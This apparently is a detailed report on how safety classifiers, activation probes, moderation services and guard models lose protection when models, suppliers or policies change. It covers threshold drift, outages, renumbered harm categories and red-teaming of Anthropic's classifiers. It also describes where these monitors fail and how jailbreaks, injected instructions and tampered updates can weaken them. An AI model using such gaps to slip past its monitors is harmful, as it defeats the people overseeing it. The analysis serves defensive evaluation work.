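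The kind of training may also matter. In a controlled experiment, Shire and Kim trained one Mistral model further on general instructions and, separately, on examples of safe behaviour. The safety training moved the probe's false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over layers. They interpret this as a shift in the model's representation of benign prompts towards the side that the probe classifies as harmful. With both kinds of training, the error was already at its largest after 25 steps. They did one training run of each kind, so chance may account for part of the gap. If the pattern holds, a developer that trains its model to be safer should expect the probe to need adjustment afterwards.

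All these results apply to a developer who replaces the model without changing the probe or its threshold. Shire and Kim didn't observe any company doing this. Commercial products, including Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable 5, do use probes, but a careful developer may refit or retest them with each new model. The study also used small models, with at most 9 billion parameters, and the researchers chose their definition of damage after seeing the first scores.

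Independent work found the same pattern with different models. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on four base models and applied them to successors that had learned to reason from another model's written solutions. AUROC on his main test changed by about 0.01 at most, and he concluded that auditors can reuse such probes. But at the default threshold, the share of benign prompts flagged because they sounded harmful rose from 29–42% on the base models to 38–68% on the successors. Both findings are sound, since the probes still ranked prompts about as well as before, but anyone who used them without adjusting the threshold would have blocked many more of these prompts.

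### Which checks notice the change

The best-known benchmark for outdated probes, *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026), judges them by AUROC. It tested probes for four purposes on two open models under 12 kinds of update, counting a fall of 0.05 or more as a big drop and a final value below 0.70 as an operational failure. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights, 43% of the probes had a big drop and 14% failed. Big drops were more common among probes for personal data (57%) than among probes that separate unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording (8%).

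So an update can damage the ranking too, and more often than the 18 cases suggest. In Shire and Kim's own LoRA runs, AUROC typically fell by about 0.009, compared with 0.037 in Duan's. The two studies used different models, data and probes, and Shire and Kim couldn't tell which of these differences explains the gap.

They turned Duan's criteria into an alarm and compared it with checks that use scores directly. The comparison covered the first-phase updates at every second layer of each model, 156 cases in all.

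| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC fell by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimated false-positive rate doubled or halved | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Counted false-positive rate doubled or halved | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| General test for any change in the distribution of scores | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The AUROC alarm missed almost all the damage. The general test caught nearly all of it but also went off in almost half of the harmless cases, because an update can change scores in ways that don't matter at the threshold.

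The developer can estimate the rate without new labels. It keeps the benign prompts that it used to set the threshold and runs them through the updated model. Their scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. If the scores are normally distributed, the share above a threshold T is 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ), and the check divides the new share by the old one. A result of at least 2 or at most 0.5 triggers the alarm. With a threshold of 2.33, a move from mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2 raises the estimated share from 1% to 6.4%, which triggers the alarm.

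A developer could also count how many stored prompts now reach the threshold, and the table shows that this works about as well. The count depends on few prompts, since only about ten of the 1,000 reach a 1% threshold before the update. The estimate uses all 1,000 scores, but it requires the bell curve to roughly fit the scores in the tail.

Shire and Kim tested how well the mean and standard deviation of benign prompts' scores predict changes in the false-positive rate, using what they call a two-moment model. They shifted and stretched the old scores to match the new mean and standard deviation, then counted how many passed the threshold. Each old score x became μ₁ + (x − μ₀) · σ₁/σ₀, where μ₀ and σ₀ are the old mean and standard deviation and μ₁ and σ₁ are the new ones. They wrote down predictions for 63 second-phase cases in advance, and in 90.5% of them the predicted change in the false-positive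 rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change. Shifting the scores without stretching them was that accurate in 73% of cases.

Many of those 63 cases were easy to get right because the rate had barely changed. In the 22 where it had really changed, the full model was right 77% of the time, compared with 41% for the shift alone. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from benign scores shifting and spreading out together. The full model needs scores from the updated model, so it can explain a change afterwards but can't forecast one.

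### Re-setting the threshold, and what that leaves unknown

The repair that takes the least work keeps the old probe and changes only its threshold. The developer scores the stored benign prompts on the updated model and picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than 1% of them. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 stored prompts in the nine first-phase cases. In every case, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

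If an update has only shifted the scores, this repair restores the old rates for both benign and harmful requests. In the invented example where every score fell by 1, a new threshold of 1.33 again flags 1% of benign and 75% of harmful requests. Results for real updates varied. For the Mistral update with the largest damage, the detection rate was 39.6% before the update, 79.1% after it with the old threshold, and 35.1% with the new threshold. On the second set of prompts, it fell from 71.3% before the update to 62.6% after the repair. In the other seven cases, detection after the repair was close to its old level or above it.

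Developers can't detect that loss with benign prompts. In both Mistral cases, the false-positive rate was back on target, and only tests on labeled harmful prompts showed that the probe now caught fewer of them. A developer that has reset a threshold this way knows how many harmless requests it will block but has to measure detection again. To support a claim about determined attackers, it also has to test disguised harmful requests, since the update may have affected them differently.

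Other studies suggest the loss can be large. In Duan's tests, the typical probe for harmful requests lost only 0.024 in AUROC, but the share of harmful prompts it could catch at a false-positive rate of 1% fell by 10 percentage points. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a test in which a model was fine-tuned on a few examples and the threshold of an unchanged probe was then reset, using 100 benign prompts, to target a false-positive rate of 5%. The actual rate on other benign prompts was between 4% and 9%, and accuracy on an equal mix of harmful and benign prompts ranged from 59.5% to 85%. At the lowest accuracy, the probe caught only about a quarter of the harmful prompts, even though its false-positive rate was near the target.

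The stored prompts also have to resemble real traffic. *The Base Case* found that re-setting a threshold restored the rate only when the benign prompts came from the same population as those used to set the original threshold. A coding product's old prompts would be a poor basis for setting the threshold on a new medical product. In attack experiments, Shire and Kim found that someone who can tamper with the update or the stored prompts can weaken the probe.

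Duan proposed a different repair. He ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and computed a transformation that maps the new activations back onto the old ones, so that the old probe could still be used. This repaired all 111 damaged cases he tried, but he again measured success by AUROC. When Shire and Kim tried the idea, it preserved AUROC everywhere, but one common way of computing the transformation left the false-positive rate well off target in all 27 cases they examined, and a second way did so in 13 of the 27. Anyone who uses this repair still has to check the threshold.

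A developer could instead build the probe so that it depends less on one model's activations. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, train a probe on how similar each request's activations are to those of several hundred fixed example requests. Two models may have quite different activations but similar patterns of resemblance between requests, so the same probe can work on both. It held up better than an ordinary probe when the researchers quantised or fine-tuned the model. Moving it to an entirely different model was riskier. On one set of prompts, average AUROC for spotting unsafe answers fell from 0.95 to 0.86. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B it was 0.58, not far from chance, though unsafe answers were too rare there for a precise figure. The losses at a fixed false-positive rate were larger than the drop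 in AUROC.

### Compressed models

Companies often quantise a model, storing its weights with fewer bits so that it costs less to run. Users see the same model name and mostly the same answers. Of the 840 quantised cases in Duan's study, none failed and about 2% had a big drop in AUROC. Quantising is designed to preserve a model's behaviour, and apparently it keeps the activations similar too. Fine-tuning an already quantised model did the most harm of any update he tried, with big drops in 54% of cases.

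This is reassuring about ranking, but it doesn't show whether the old threshold still works, because Duan didn't report how many benign prompts it flagged afterwards. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous 2026 submission, which found that one form of pruning, which deletes part of a model's weights, lowered the share of prompts a probe flagged at a fixed threshold. It also found that a probe could keep its AUROC on a compressed model that had become less reliable at refusing. The model's own refusals are one of the layers a system-level assessment covers, so protection can weaken there while the classifier works as before.

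### New answers for an old output classifier

Changes in a model's activations don't affect classifiers that read only text, but an output classifier can still be affected by changes in what the model writes. A new model may give longer answers, use different terms or spread a procedure over several replies. The classifier was trained on examples in an older style, so it may score the new answers higher or lower. There seems to be no published measurement of how much this matters for a deployed output classifier.

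The answers used to test a classifier can come from a different model than the one it will protect. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards report gives an example. To compare its new classifiers with the earlier ones, the company disguised 25 harmful biology questions with known jailbreak techniques and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them, an older model than the one the new classifiers were about to protect. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of roughly 10,000 test items. A block of either the question or the answer counted, so part of this result doesn't depend on the answering model. The rest may not carry over to a model that writes differently.

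Anthropic also excluded from its test disguises that were too complex for an unguarded model to answer. That is sensible for one model, because an attack that produces nonsense does no harm. But a more capable model may understand some of the disguises its predecessor couldn't, and the classifier won't have been tested on them. Upgrading the main model can therefore create new jailbreaks even if the classifier hasn't changed.

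### A different fallback model

Where a flagged request goes to a weaker model, as with Fable 5, the protection depends on that model as well as on the classifier's detection rate. Suppose a classifier flags 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and the fallback model gives a useful answer to 1% of the flagged ones. Together with the 50 requests the classifier missed, about 60 may succeed. If the developer replaces the fallback model with a more capable one that usefully answers 10%, the total rises to 145, even though the classifier's detection rate is still 95%. The developer therefore needs to test the new fallback model on the requests that the classifier sends to it.

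### New places to use the same model

A new product can send a classifier inputs that its tests never included, such as long documents, which are a known problem for probes. A probe that averages over tokens gives a harmful passage of 100 tokens half the weight in a message of 200 tokens, but only 0.5% in a document of 20,000. According to the research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*, Google DeepMind found that simple probes trained on short texts missed 99% of attacks in long ones. A better design, which averages over short stretches of ten tokens and takes the highest result so that harmless text elsewhere can't dilute it, missed 3%, even though its training data included no long texts.

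If a company raised the length limit for uploads, it would therefore weaken a simple probe, and tests on short prompts could not show by how much. The same may happen when a company moves a chat model into a coding tool or a web-browsing agent, where most of the text comes from files and web pages. Anthropic says that it tests whether its safeguards perform consistently across products, and that it reviews them before it puts an existing model on a new product.

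### Outages

Protection can fail most completely when the classifier doesn't run. Developers can set the system to withhold answers whenever the classifier fails to respond, which preserves the protection but gives users error messages, or to send the answers anyway, which keeps the product working without one of its safeguards.

In a footnote to its 2025 report, Anthropic says it would treat an outage that lets harmful answers through as similar to, but worse than, a period when a universal jailbreak is available. It expects such outages to be rare. Anthropic doesn't explain there why an outage would be worse. One possible reason is that nobody has to find or learn a jailbreak during an outage. Another is that the answers arrive in full quality, whereas jailbreaks tend to degrade them. But an attacker has to ask during the outage and may not know that the classifier is down. The input classifier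 may also still be running.

Under Anthropic's comparison, outages and jailbreaks both count toward the total time that protection is weakened. Its estimate for public jailbreaks is at most one day in five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. An output classifier that was down 1% of the time would add fewer than four days, so short technical failures matter less than gaps that go unnoticed for a long time. During the contractors' 11 months without the biology classifiers, rerunning the original tests on those classifiers would have given the original results, because the fault was in which conversations reached them.

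## What happens when the classifier is a moderation service or guard model from an outside supplier?

Many companies that build on a language model use another company's safety classifier, either by sending messages to a moderation endpoint or by running a guard model themselves. Suppose a tutoring company's chatbot blocks any message that a moderation endpoint scores at 0.7 or higher for self-harm. Before launch, the company tested this threshold on its own prompts, where it caught 90% of the harmful ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. The company bases its safety claim on these two figures. The supplier can invalidate them by replacing the model, rescaling the scores, changing the list of harms or closing the service, even if the tutoring company doesn't change its own code.

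### A new model behind the same address

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered Perspective API, a free service that scores text for toxicity, since 2017. At its peak, the service handled 500 million requests a day, some for the comment sections of major newspapers. According to *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a changelog or letting customers stay on an old version. It announced some updates in an online group but told users it couldn't announce all of them.

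*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. The researchers used RealToxicityPrompts, a public set of about 100,000 sentence openings that its creators had scored with Perspective before September 2020. In February 2023 they sent the same text to Perspective again. At a threshold of 0.5, the number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 went the other way.

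A company that blocked text at 0.5 would have blocked about half as much of this material as before. It could not have told from the counts whether its protection had weakened, because they compare the two models' scores with each other, not with human judgements. The newer model may have missed more toxic text or stopped flagging harmless text. The fall would probably have been smaller on ordinary traffic, because the dataset's creators had picked sentences by their old scores, with a quarter from the highest range, and so included unusually many texts that the old model had overrated.

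The shift also differed between categories. Perspective scored several kinds of content separately, and by the researchers' measure, its threat scores moved about twice as far as its toxicity scores, while its flirtation scores moved half as far. A deployer that checked only the toxicity scores would have underestimated the change in threat scores.

Some of these changes happened within months. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of a recently published method for making language models less toxic, its average worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain this. They also rescored the existing outputs of 37 language models on HELM, a public benchmark that was about six months old. The scores of 13 models changed, and one model rose from 35th to 23rd place.

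OpenAI gives its customers a way to avoid silent replacement. OpenAI's *omni-moderation* page lists two names for its moderation model. OpenAI can point omni-moderation-latest at a newer model, while omni-moderation-2024-09-26 is a snapshot, a fixed version whose behaviour OpenAI intends to keep consistent. In May 2026 both names pointed to the same model, so a customer could switch to the snapshot without changing any of the model's decisions. The customer's test results would then stay valid for longer, but the customer would miss any improvements until it chose to move to a newer version.

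Customers can easily end up using a moving name, which the supplier can point to a new version. OpenAI uses one in the examples in its moderation guide, and *OpenAI Moderation Guardrails*, the setup instructions for a commercial gateway called AISIX, tells customers to keep it. The word "stable" in a name doesn't guarantee a fixed version either. For the previous generation, OpenAI offered both text-moderation-latest and text-moderation-stable and listed the same version behind both.

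### Recalibrated scores

A supplier can also change what a score means. Suppose 40% of the messages scoring about 0.7 for self-harm are actually harmful. The supplier rescales the scores to match these probabilities, so the same messages now score 0.4 and get past the tutoring company's threshold. The model still ranks messages in the same order, and the supplier can truthfully report that its scores have become more accurate. If nothing else has changed, the company can restore its old protection by lowering its threshold to 0.4.

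Real updates tend to change more than the scale of the scores. In September 2024 OpenAI replaced its text-only moderation model with one built on GPT-4o. OpenAI said in *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) that scores now corresponded more closely to the probability of a policy violation. The new model also ranked content differently, so no new threshold could reproduce all the old decisions. OpenAI reported improvements in 98% of the 40 languages it tested, with the biggest gains in Telugu, Bengali and Marathi. A company that chose a new threshold using only English prompts could therefore get a different balance of errors in other languages.

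OpenAI also promised that scores would be "significantly more consistent across future moderation models". As of May 2026, it listed no later snapshot, so nobody could test this. OpenAI has kept the warning about recalibration in its moderation guide.

A well-calibrated score can still mislead a deployer whose traffic differs from the supplier's test data. As Hartmann and colleagues explain, Jigsaw normalised Perspective's scores on a dataset that was half toxic. If such a score is accurate, toxic text is four times as likely as non-toxic text to receive a 0.8. On a forum where 1% of posts are toxic, the odds that a post with this score is toxic are 4 to 99, a probability of about 4% rather than the 80% a forum operator might assume.

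Suppliers could keep thresholds valid for longer by tying scores to the false-positive rate. Shire and Kim describe how a researcher named Berlin does this for security detectors, whose scores also change with retraining. At each release, he uses the new model's scores on benign samples to calculate the false-positive rate at each score. A customer who chooses a 1% false-positive rate then keeps getting roughly 1% on similar traffic. The detection rate may still change, as it may whenever a threshold is re-set on benign prompts.

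### A changed list of harms

OpenAI's 2024 moderation model added two categories to the existing 11. One, called illicit, covers advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift. The other covers wrongdoing that involves violence. The effect on each customer depended on how its software used the results.

- A customer that followed OpenAI's overall flag would presumably have started blocking questions about shoplifting, without having decided to.
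- A customer with a separate threshold for each old category would have had none for the two new ones, so its software would have ignored those scores.
- Some software uses the highest score in any category. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *openai moderation* describes a tool that blocks content if OpenAI flags it or if the highest score passes the customer's threshold. The highest of 13 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 11, so adding categories can only increase blocking if the other scores stay the same.

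In each case, a claim such as "we block harmful requests" would cover a different set of requests after the update.

The change was more hazardous in Llama Guard, a family of guard models that Meta releases for others to run. Llama Guard labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the codes of any categories violated. Meta trained Llama Guard 2, from 2024, on 11 categories. The *Llama-Guard-3-1B* page lists 13 for a small model of the next generation, and the *Llama-Guard-4-12B* page lists 14 for the 2025 version. Meta put a new category in the middle of the list, which changed the codes for most of the existing categories.

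| Code | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| S1–S4 | violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation | the same |
| S5 | specialized advice | defamation |
| S6 | privacy | specialized advice |
| S7 | intellectual property | privacy |
| S8 | indiscriminate weapons | intellectual property |
| S9 | hate | indiscriminate weapons |
| S10 | suicide and self-harm | hate |
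| S11 | sexual content | suicide and self-harm |
| S12 | – | sexual content |
| S13 | – | elections |
| S14 | – | abuse of code interpreters |

Suppose a company's software blocks only answers labelled S8, the Llama Guard 2 code for help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. Llama Guard 4 uses S8 for copyright problems and S9 for weapons. If the company switches to Llama Guard 4 without changing the software, the software will block answers with copyright problems and let weapons answers through. The new model may label every weapons answer correctly, in which case the failure would show up in a test of the whole system but not in a test of the guard model alone.

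Scores from different releases of a guard model don't measure the same thing. Llama Guard 2's score is the probability of "unsafe" at the first token of its reply, so a single number covers the whole list of harms, and that list changes between releases. For example, a false statement about the date of an election falls under a category in Llama Guard 4 but under none in Llama Guard 2. The two versions are also built on different language models, so even for a harm that both cover, a score of 0.6 may not correspond to the same false-positive rate. Meta cautions on its *Llama Guard 3 8B* page that comparing guard models is not straightforward, because each follows its own policy.

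Deployers need more than a supplier's headline results to judge an update, as Meta's comparisons between versions show. Meta reports that on XSTest, a public test that includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, Llama Guard 3 had the same F1 as Llama Guard 2 and a lower false-positive rate. Unless the F1 scores differed slightly before rounding, Llama Guard 3 must also have caught fewer of the harmful questions. F1 equals 2C/(C + A + H), where C is the number of harmful items caught, A the number of false alarms and H the number of harmful items in the test. If A falls while F1 and H stay the same, C must fall as well.

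Meta describes Llama Guard 4 as roughly matching or exceeding version 3 overall. On Meta's in-house test of model answers in English, detection rose from 65% to 69% and false positives fell from 14% to 11%, but in other languages detection fell from 45% to 43%. A company with mostly Spanish-speaking users would have lost a little protection from an upgrade that looked good on average. It would also have learned that, at Meta's setting, the guard model missed more than half of the harmful non-English answers in the test.

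### A service that closes

When a supplier withdraws a classifier, the deployer has to switch to a different one, and its old threshold no longer applies. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company told users of its older text-moderation models on 28 April 2025 that it would remove them on 27 October. The replacement was already running, so customers had six months to send the same prompts to both and choose new thresholds. After the shutdown, customers could no longer run the old models, so any company that hadn't saved its scores couldn't find out which messages the new model handled differently.

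Switching classifiers can take a one-line edit that replaces the model's name, so it is easy to keep the old threshold by mistake. Because both classifiers return scores between 0 and 1, the software would keep running without errors.

Perspective's customers now face a harder migration. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will run until 31 December 2026 and that it won't offer direct help with migration. Perspective scores profanity and insults, but OpenAI's endpoint has no categories for them, so a forum that promised to filter profanity would need another tool if it switched to that endpoint. One user who asked about alternatives on the support site of Discourse, a forum software company, was advised to use a general language model.

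Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Even after the shutdown, a deployer can run a replacement classifier on some of this text and see where it disagrees with Perspective. The comparison will be most useful if the deployer's traffic resembles the datasets, and it can't show which classifier is right.

Services can also fail for an hour or two. Customers of OpenAI's moderation endpoint met more errors than usual for about 90 minutes on 6 June 2025, according to OpenAI's *Elevated error rates for omni-moderation-latest between 18:50 UTC and 20:20 UTC* (2025). Customers can now request moderation scores together with a model's answer, but OpenAI says an error message may replace the scores while the answer arrives as usual. The customer's software has to check for this, because if it treats a missing score as a low one,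 every harmful answer passes until the service recovers. The AISIX instructions recommend blocking the request when the check can't run.

### Guard models that read the policy when they run

Some guard models let the deployer change the definition of harm without any training. Llama Guard's categories are part of its prompt, and Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* page points developers to a template for adding their own. OpenAI went further in October 2025 with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guard models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) explains that the deployer supplies a written policy along with the content, and the guard model reasons about whether the content violates the policy before giving a label.

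Suppose the tutoring company's policy tells the guard model to flag instructions for making explosives. After complaints from chemistry teachers, an employee adds an exception for school lessons. From the next request on, someone who asks for the same instructions "for a school lesson" may get them. The weights haven't changed, so a record that lists only the guard model's version would show no update. When Anthropic changes the rules behind its Constitutional Classifiers, it has to retrain them, and that is a natural point to test them. The tutoring company can change its policy without retraining, so it has to arrange a test for each edit itself. Its record of the safeguard configuration needs to include the exact policy text and the reasoning effort, which the company can set to low, medium or high.

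Editing a policy also changes which answers are correct. A test prompt about explosives in the classroom that was labeled "harmful" under the old wording may need the label "harmless" under the new one. Similarly, OpenAI had to adapt one of its policies to test gpt-oss-safeguard on a 2022 moderation dataset, because its policies had changed since then.

In return, the company can respond to a new threat within minutes, whereas each round of Sangfor's retraining took 16 to 24 hours. But the guard model may not apply the new rule correctly. In an internal test, OpenAI gave each model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the labels for all of them were right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general models they came from.

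These figures understate the model's accuracy on each policy, because one wrong label makes the whole answer count as wrong. If the test had used ten policies and mistakes were independent, 92.6% accuracy on each policy would produce 46.3% overall. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies the test used. It also doesn't report whether adding one policy makes the guard model worse at applying the others, which a deployer would need to know before assuming that an edit affects only one subject.

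According to OpenAI, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. Reasoning through a policy also takes time and computing power. In its own similar system, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to select what the reasoning model examines, so a new rule has no effect on content that they don't pass on.

Attackers may also put their own instructions in the text they submit, since the guard model reads that text together with the policy. OpenAI ran a related test in a chat setting, in which users tried to make a model produce a phrase that its system prompt told it to withhold. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 73% of cases and the smaller one in 51%, both somewhat worse than the models they were based on. OpenAI doesn't intend these models for chat, and the test didn't measure classification,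 but the results give a deployer reason to try such attacks on its own policy and repeat them after editing it.

### What suppliers tell their customers

How long a deployer can rely on its own tests depends partly on who controls the version.

| Classifier | Can the deployer keep a version? | Notice before a change | Notice before withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Yes, through a dated snapshot, until OpenAI retires it | General warning that scores may need recalibration | Normally at least six months for generally available models |
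| Perspective API | No | Announcements of some updates | Service ends on 31 December 2026 |
| Llama Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard on the deployer's own computers | Yes | None needed, since the deployer installs each new version | None needed, since the downloaded copy keeps running |

A deployer that pays a cloud company to run Llama Guard loses some of the advantage in the last row, because the cloud company decides which versions to offer.

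OpenAI emails active customers before it retires a model, and publishes the shutdown date in a form that software can check. It reserves the right to act faster for safety or compliance reasons. Its list of planned retirements in November 2026 didn't include the current moderation model. The notice periods apply to retirements, but not to upgrades of the model behind the moving name. A customer that uses that name could send the same stored prompts every day and watch for changes in the scores, much as Pozzobon and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. The customer could then tell that something had changed, but would need labelled prompts to tell whether protection had improved.

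Even when the version is fixed, a deployer lacks some information about the classifier. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (June 2026) gives a test AUPRC for each category, which summarises how well the scores separate harmful from harmless content across all thresholds. The values range from 0.950 for sexual content to 0.637 for threatening harassment. OpenAI doesn't give the thresholds it uses to flag content, or the detection and false-positive rates at those thresholds. A customer that relies on the flags can only estimate these figures by testing.

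The tests also date from the model's release in September 2024, use public datasets, and include no results for people who deliberately disguise requests to a chatbot. A deployer also can't assume that the documentation lists every limit of the service. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each text and that Jigsaw's published documentation left this out. A company that tested it on short comments would have had no reason to suspect that text after the 501st character went unchecked.

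## Does red-teaming of one classifier version support claims about the next?

Thorough red-teaming of a classifier can take thousands of hours, so a developer that updates one has good reason to reuse the results from the previous version. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it deployed its classifiers against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It based part of its case on a public challenge to earlier classifiers, in which only four people got answers to all eight questions.

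Those four averaged about 50 hours each. The sixth question alone took at least 40 rounds of feedback from an automatic grader, and a real attacker has no such grader to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Anthropic gave two reasons for caution besides the new classifiers' smaller size and lower false-positive target, and both would apply even if the classifiers had stayed the same. First, some questions are easier to get answered than others, so a weapon builder's questions might take less work than the eight in the challenge. Second, few AI systems used such classifiers at the time, so attackers had had little practice against them and would probably improve.

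### Replaying old attacks on the new version

Anthropic compared its new classifiers with older ones by running both on attacks from outsiders who had tested an early version in a bug bounty. It used only attacks that had drawn out at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The previous system blocked 93.1% of them, and the release candidate (the version Anthropic was preparing to deploy) blocked 98.3%.

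The release candidate missed only 1.7% of the collection, so negative flips can't have exceeded 1.7% of it. The replay therefore shows that neither the smaller size nor the lower false-positive target reopened a large group of known attacks.

The replay is much weaker evidence that the release candidate was the more robust of the two. People who attack a classifier build on whatever gets past it, so many of their attacks exploit that classifier's particular mistakes. A different classifier may do better on these attacks simply because it makes different mistakes.

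Suppose classifiers A and B each miss 1% of the tricks that testers think of, and B's misses are unrelated to A's. Testers try 1,000 tricks on A, then write ten more attacks based on each of the ten that get through. A misses 110 of the resulting 1,100 attacks, or 10%, while B misses about 11, or 1%. B looks ten times better, but testers who had started with B would have reached the opposite conclusion.

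The bias shrinks if the two versions share gaps, as they may if the developer trained both on similar data. If B shared five of A's ten gaps, it would miss about 60 of the 1,100 attacks, or 5.5%, and would still look almost twice as good as A.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test, run without classifiers, of how often several models refused jailbreak prompts written by automated attackers. The new model, GPT-6 Astra, did better than two of its predecessors. OpenAI notes that the predecessors' lower scores were to be expected, because the prompts had been designed to beat earlier GPT models.

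It is hard to say how much of Anthropic's improvement from 93.1% to 98.3% has the same cause. Anthropic doesn't specify which early version the bug bounty participants attacked. The replay favoured the release candidate if they attacked the previous system in the comparison, but it may have favoured both systems about equally if they attacked a third version. Anthropic also doesn't say whether it trained the new classifiers on similar attacks, which would have helped them more with known jailbreaks than with new ones.

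The 50-hour figure probably comes from yet another version. Anthropic says the system that scored 93.1% withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming without anyone finding a universal jailbreak. That description fits the earlier exercise with 405 invited testers, but not the public challenge, where four people answered every question. So the replay apparently doesn't connect the release candidate to the classifiers that took 50 hours to beat.

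Anthropic's safety argument depends on new attacks taking a long time to find, and even a replay on the right version couldn't show how long that takes. Suppose an attacker tries 20 new attacks an hour. If one in 1,000 works, the first success takes 50 hours on average, and if one in 100 works, it takes five. Two classifiers that differ this much could both block 98.3% of an old collection of attacks, because the collection need not contain any of the new ones that beat them.

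Anthropic had other evidence about the new version. Its own teams and outside partners attacked release candidates and found several jailbreaks, most of which produced badly degraded answers, and the company says it had an effective fix for each. It did not publish the hours spent or the number of testers, so outsiders cannot compare this work with the 50-hour figure. Anthropic also tested undisguised requests. The new classifiers blocked every item from an internal trial on planning an attack, along with 64.6% and 72.3% of the items in two public benchmarks. Anthropic had expected to block fewer of the benchmark items because their makers had left out the most dangerous questions.

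After the release, Anthropic relied on its bug bounty to keep testing the classifiers. The top reward was $26,000, which Anthropic calculated as $520 an hour for a jailbreak that takes a skilled person 50 hours. The company thus used the old result to help judge how much to offer in a new test. If the deployed classifiers took 150 hours to beat, the same reward would come to about $173 an hour, and fewer skilled people might try. A lack of reported jailbreaks would then be weaker evidence that the classifiers work.

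Anthropic also argued that robustness should improve from one version to the next, because training against one kind of jailbreak can help against quite different kinds. If so, a developer could treat the robustness found in old red-teaming as a minimum that later versions are likely to exceed. Anthropic had people attack each new design in its next generation of classifiers, which provides some evidence on this.

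### A redesign with new red-teaming

The Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 scored the user's question and the model's answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues found jailbreaks that took advantage of this separation, and changed the design in three steps:

1. They replaced the separate classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This made the safeguards about 50% more expensive to run.
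2. They put a cheaper classifier in front of it, as the first stage of a cascade.
3. They replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe. The probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and for those exchanges the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the second classifier's score.

After each step, red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The first row shows Anthropic's later build of the 2025 design.

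| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Found per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

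Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the 2025 design, the final system's reduction is smaller, about 29-fold.

Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic came before the redesign, since Anthropic's later build of the 2025 design already refused only 0.073%. Anthropic measured the 0.05% by running the final system in the background on real conversations in December 2025. The final system refuses slightly more than the cascade it replaced.

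Unlike the release candidate of May 2025, the final system has published robustness results from people who attacked that particular design. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it. The only high-risk vulnerability they found took 30 hours to discover, and nobody in the programme got adequate answers to all eight questions.

One success is too few for a precise comparison. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If each attempt had the same small, independent chance of success, a system no better than the 2025 design would have produced one or none about 12% of the time. For attacks that answer all eight questions, the expected number is 1.1, so the 2025 design would have produced none in a test of this size about a third of the time. In practice, attempts are not independent, since one person may send thousands of related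 ones, and this makes chance an even bigger factor.

The tests also changed. For the last two systems, Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000, paid relatively more for universal jailbreaks, and gave red-teamers sample questions with the grading criteria. Each of these changes should have made the attackers more effective, which counts in the new design's favour. But Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, and the new ones may have been harder or easier to get answered. The classifiers also guarded three different models, though Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little because robustness depends mainly on the classifiers.

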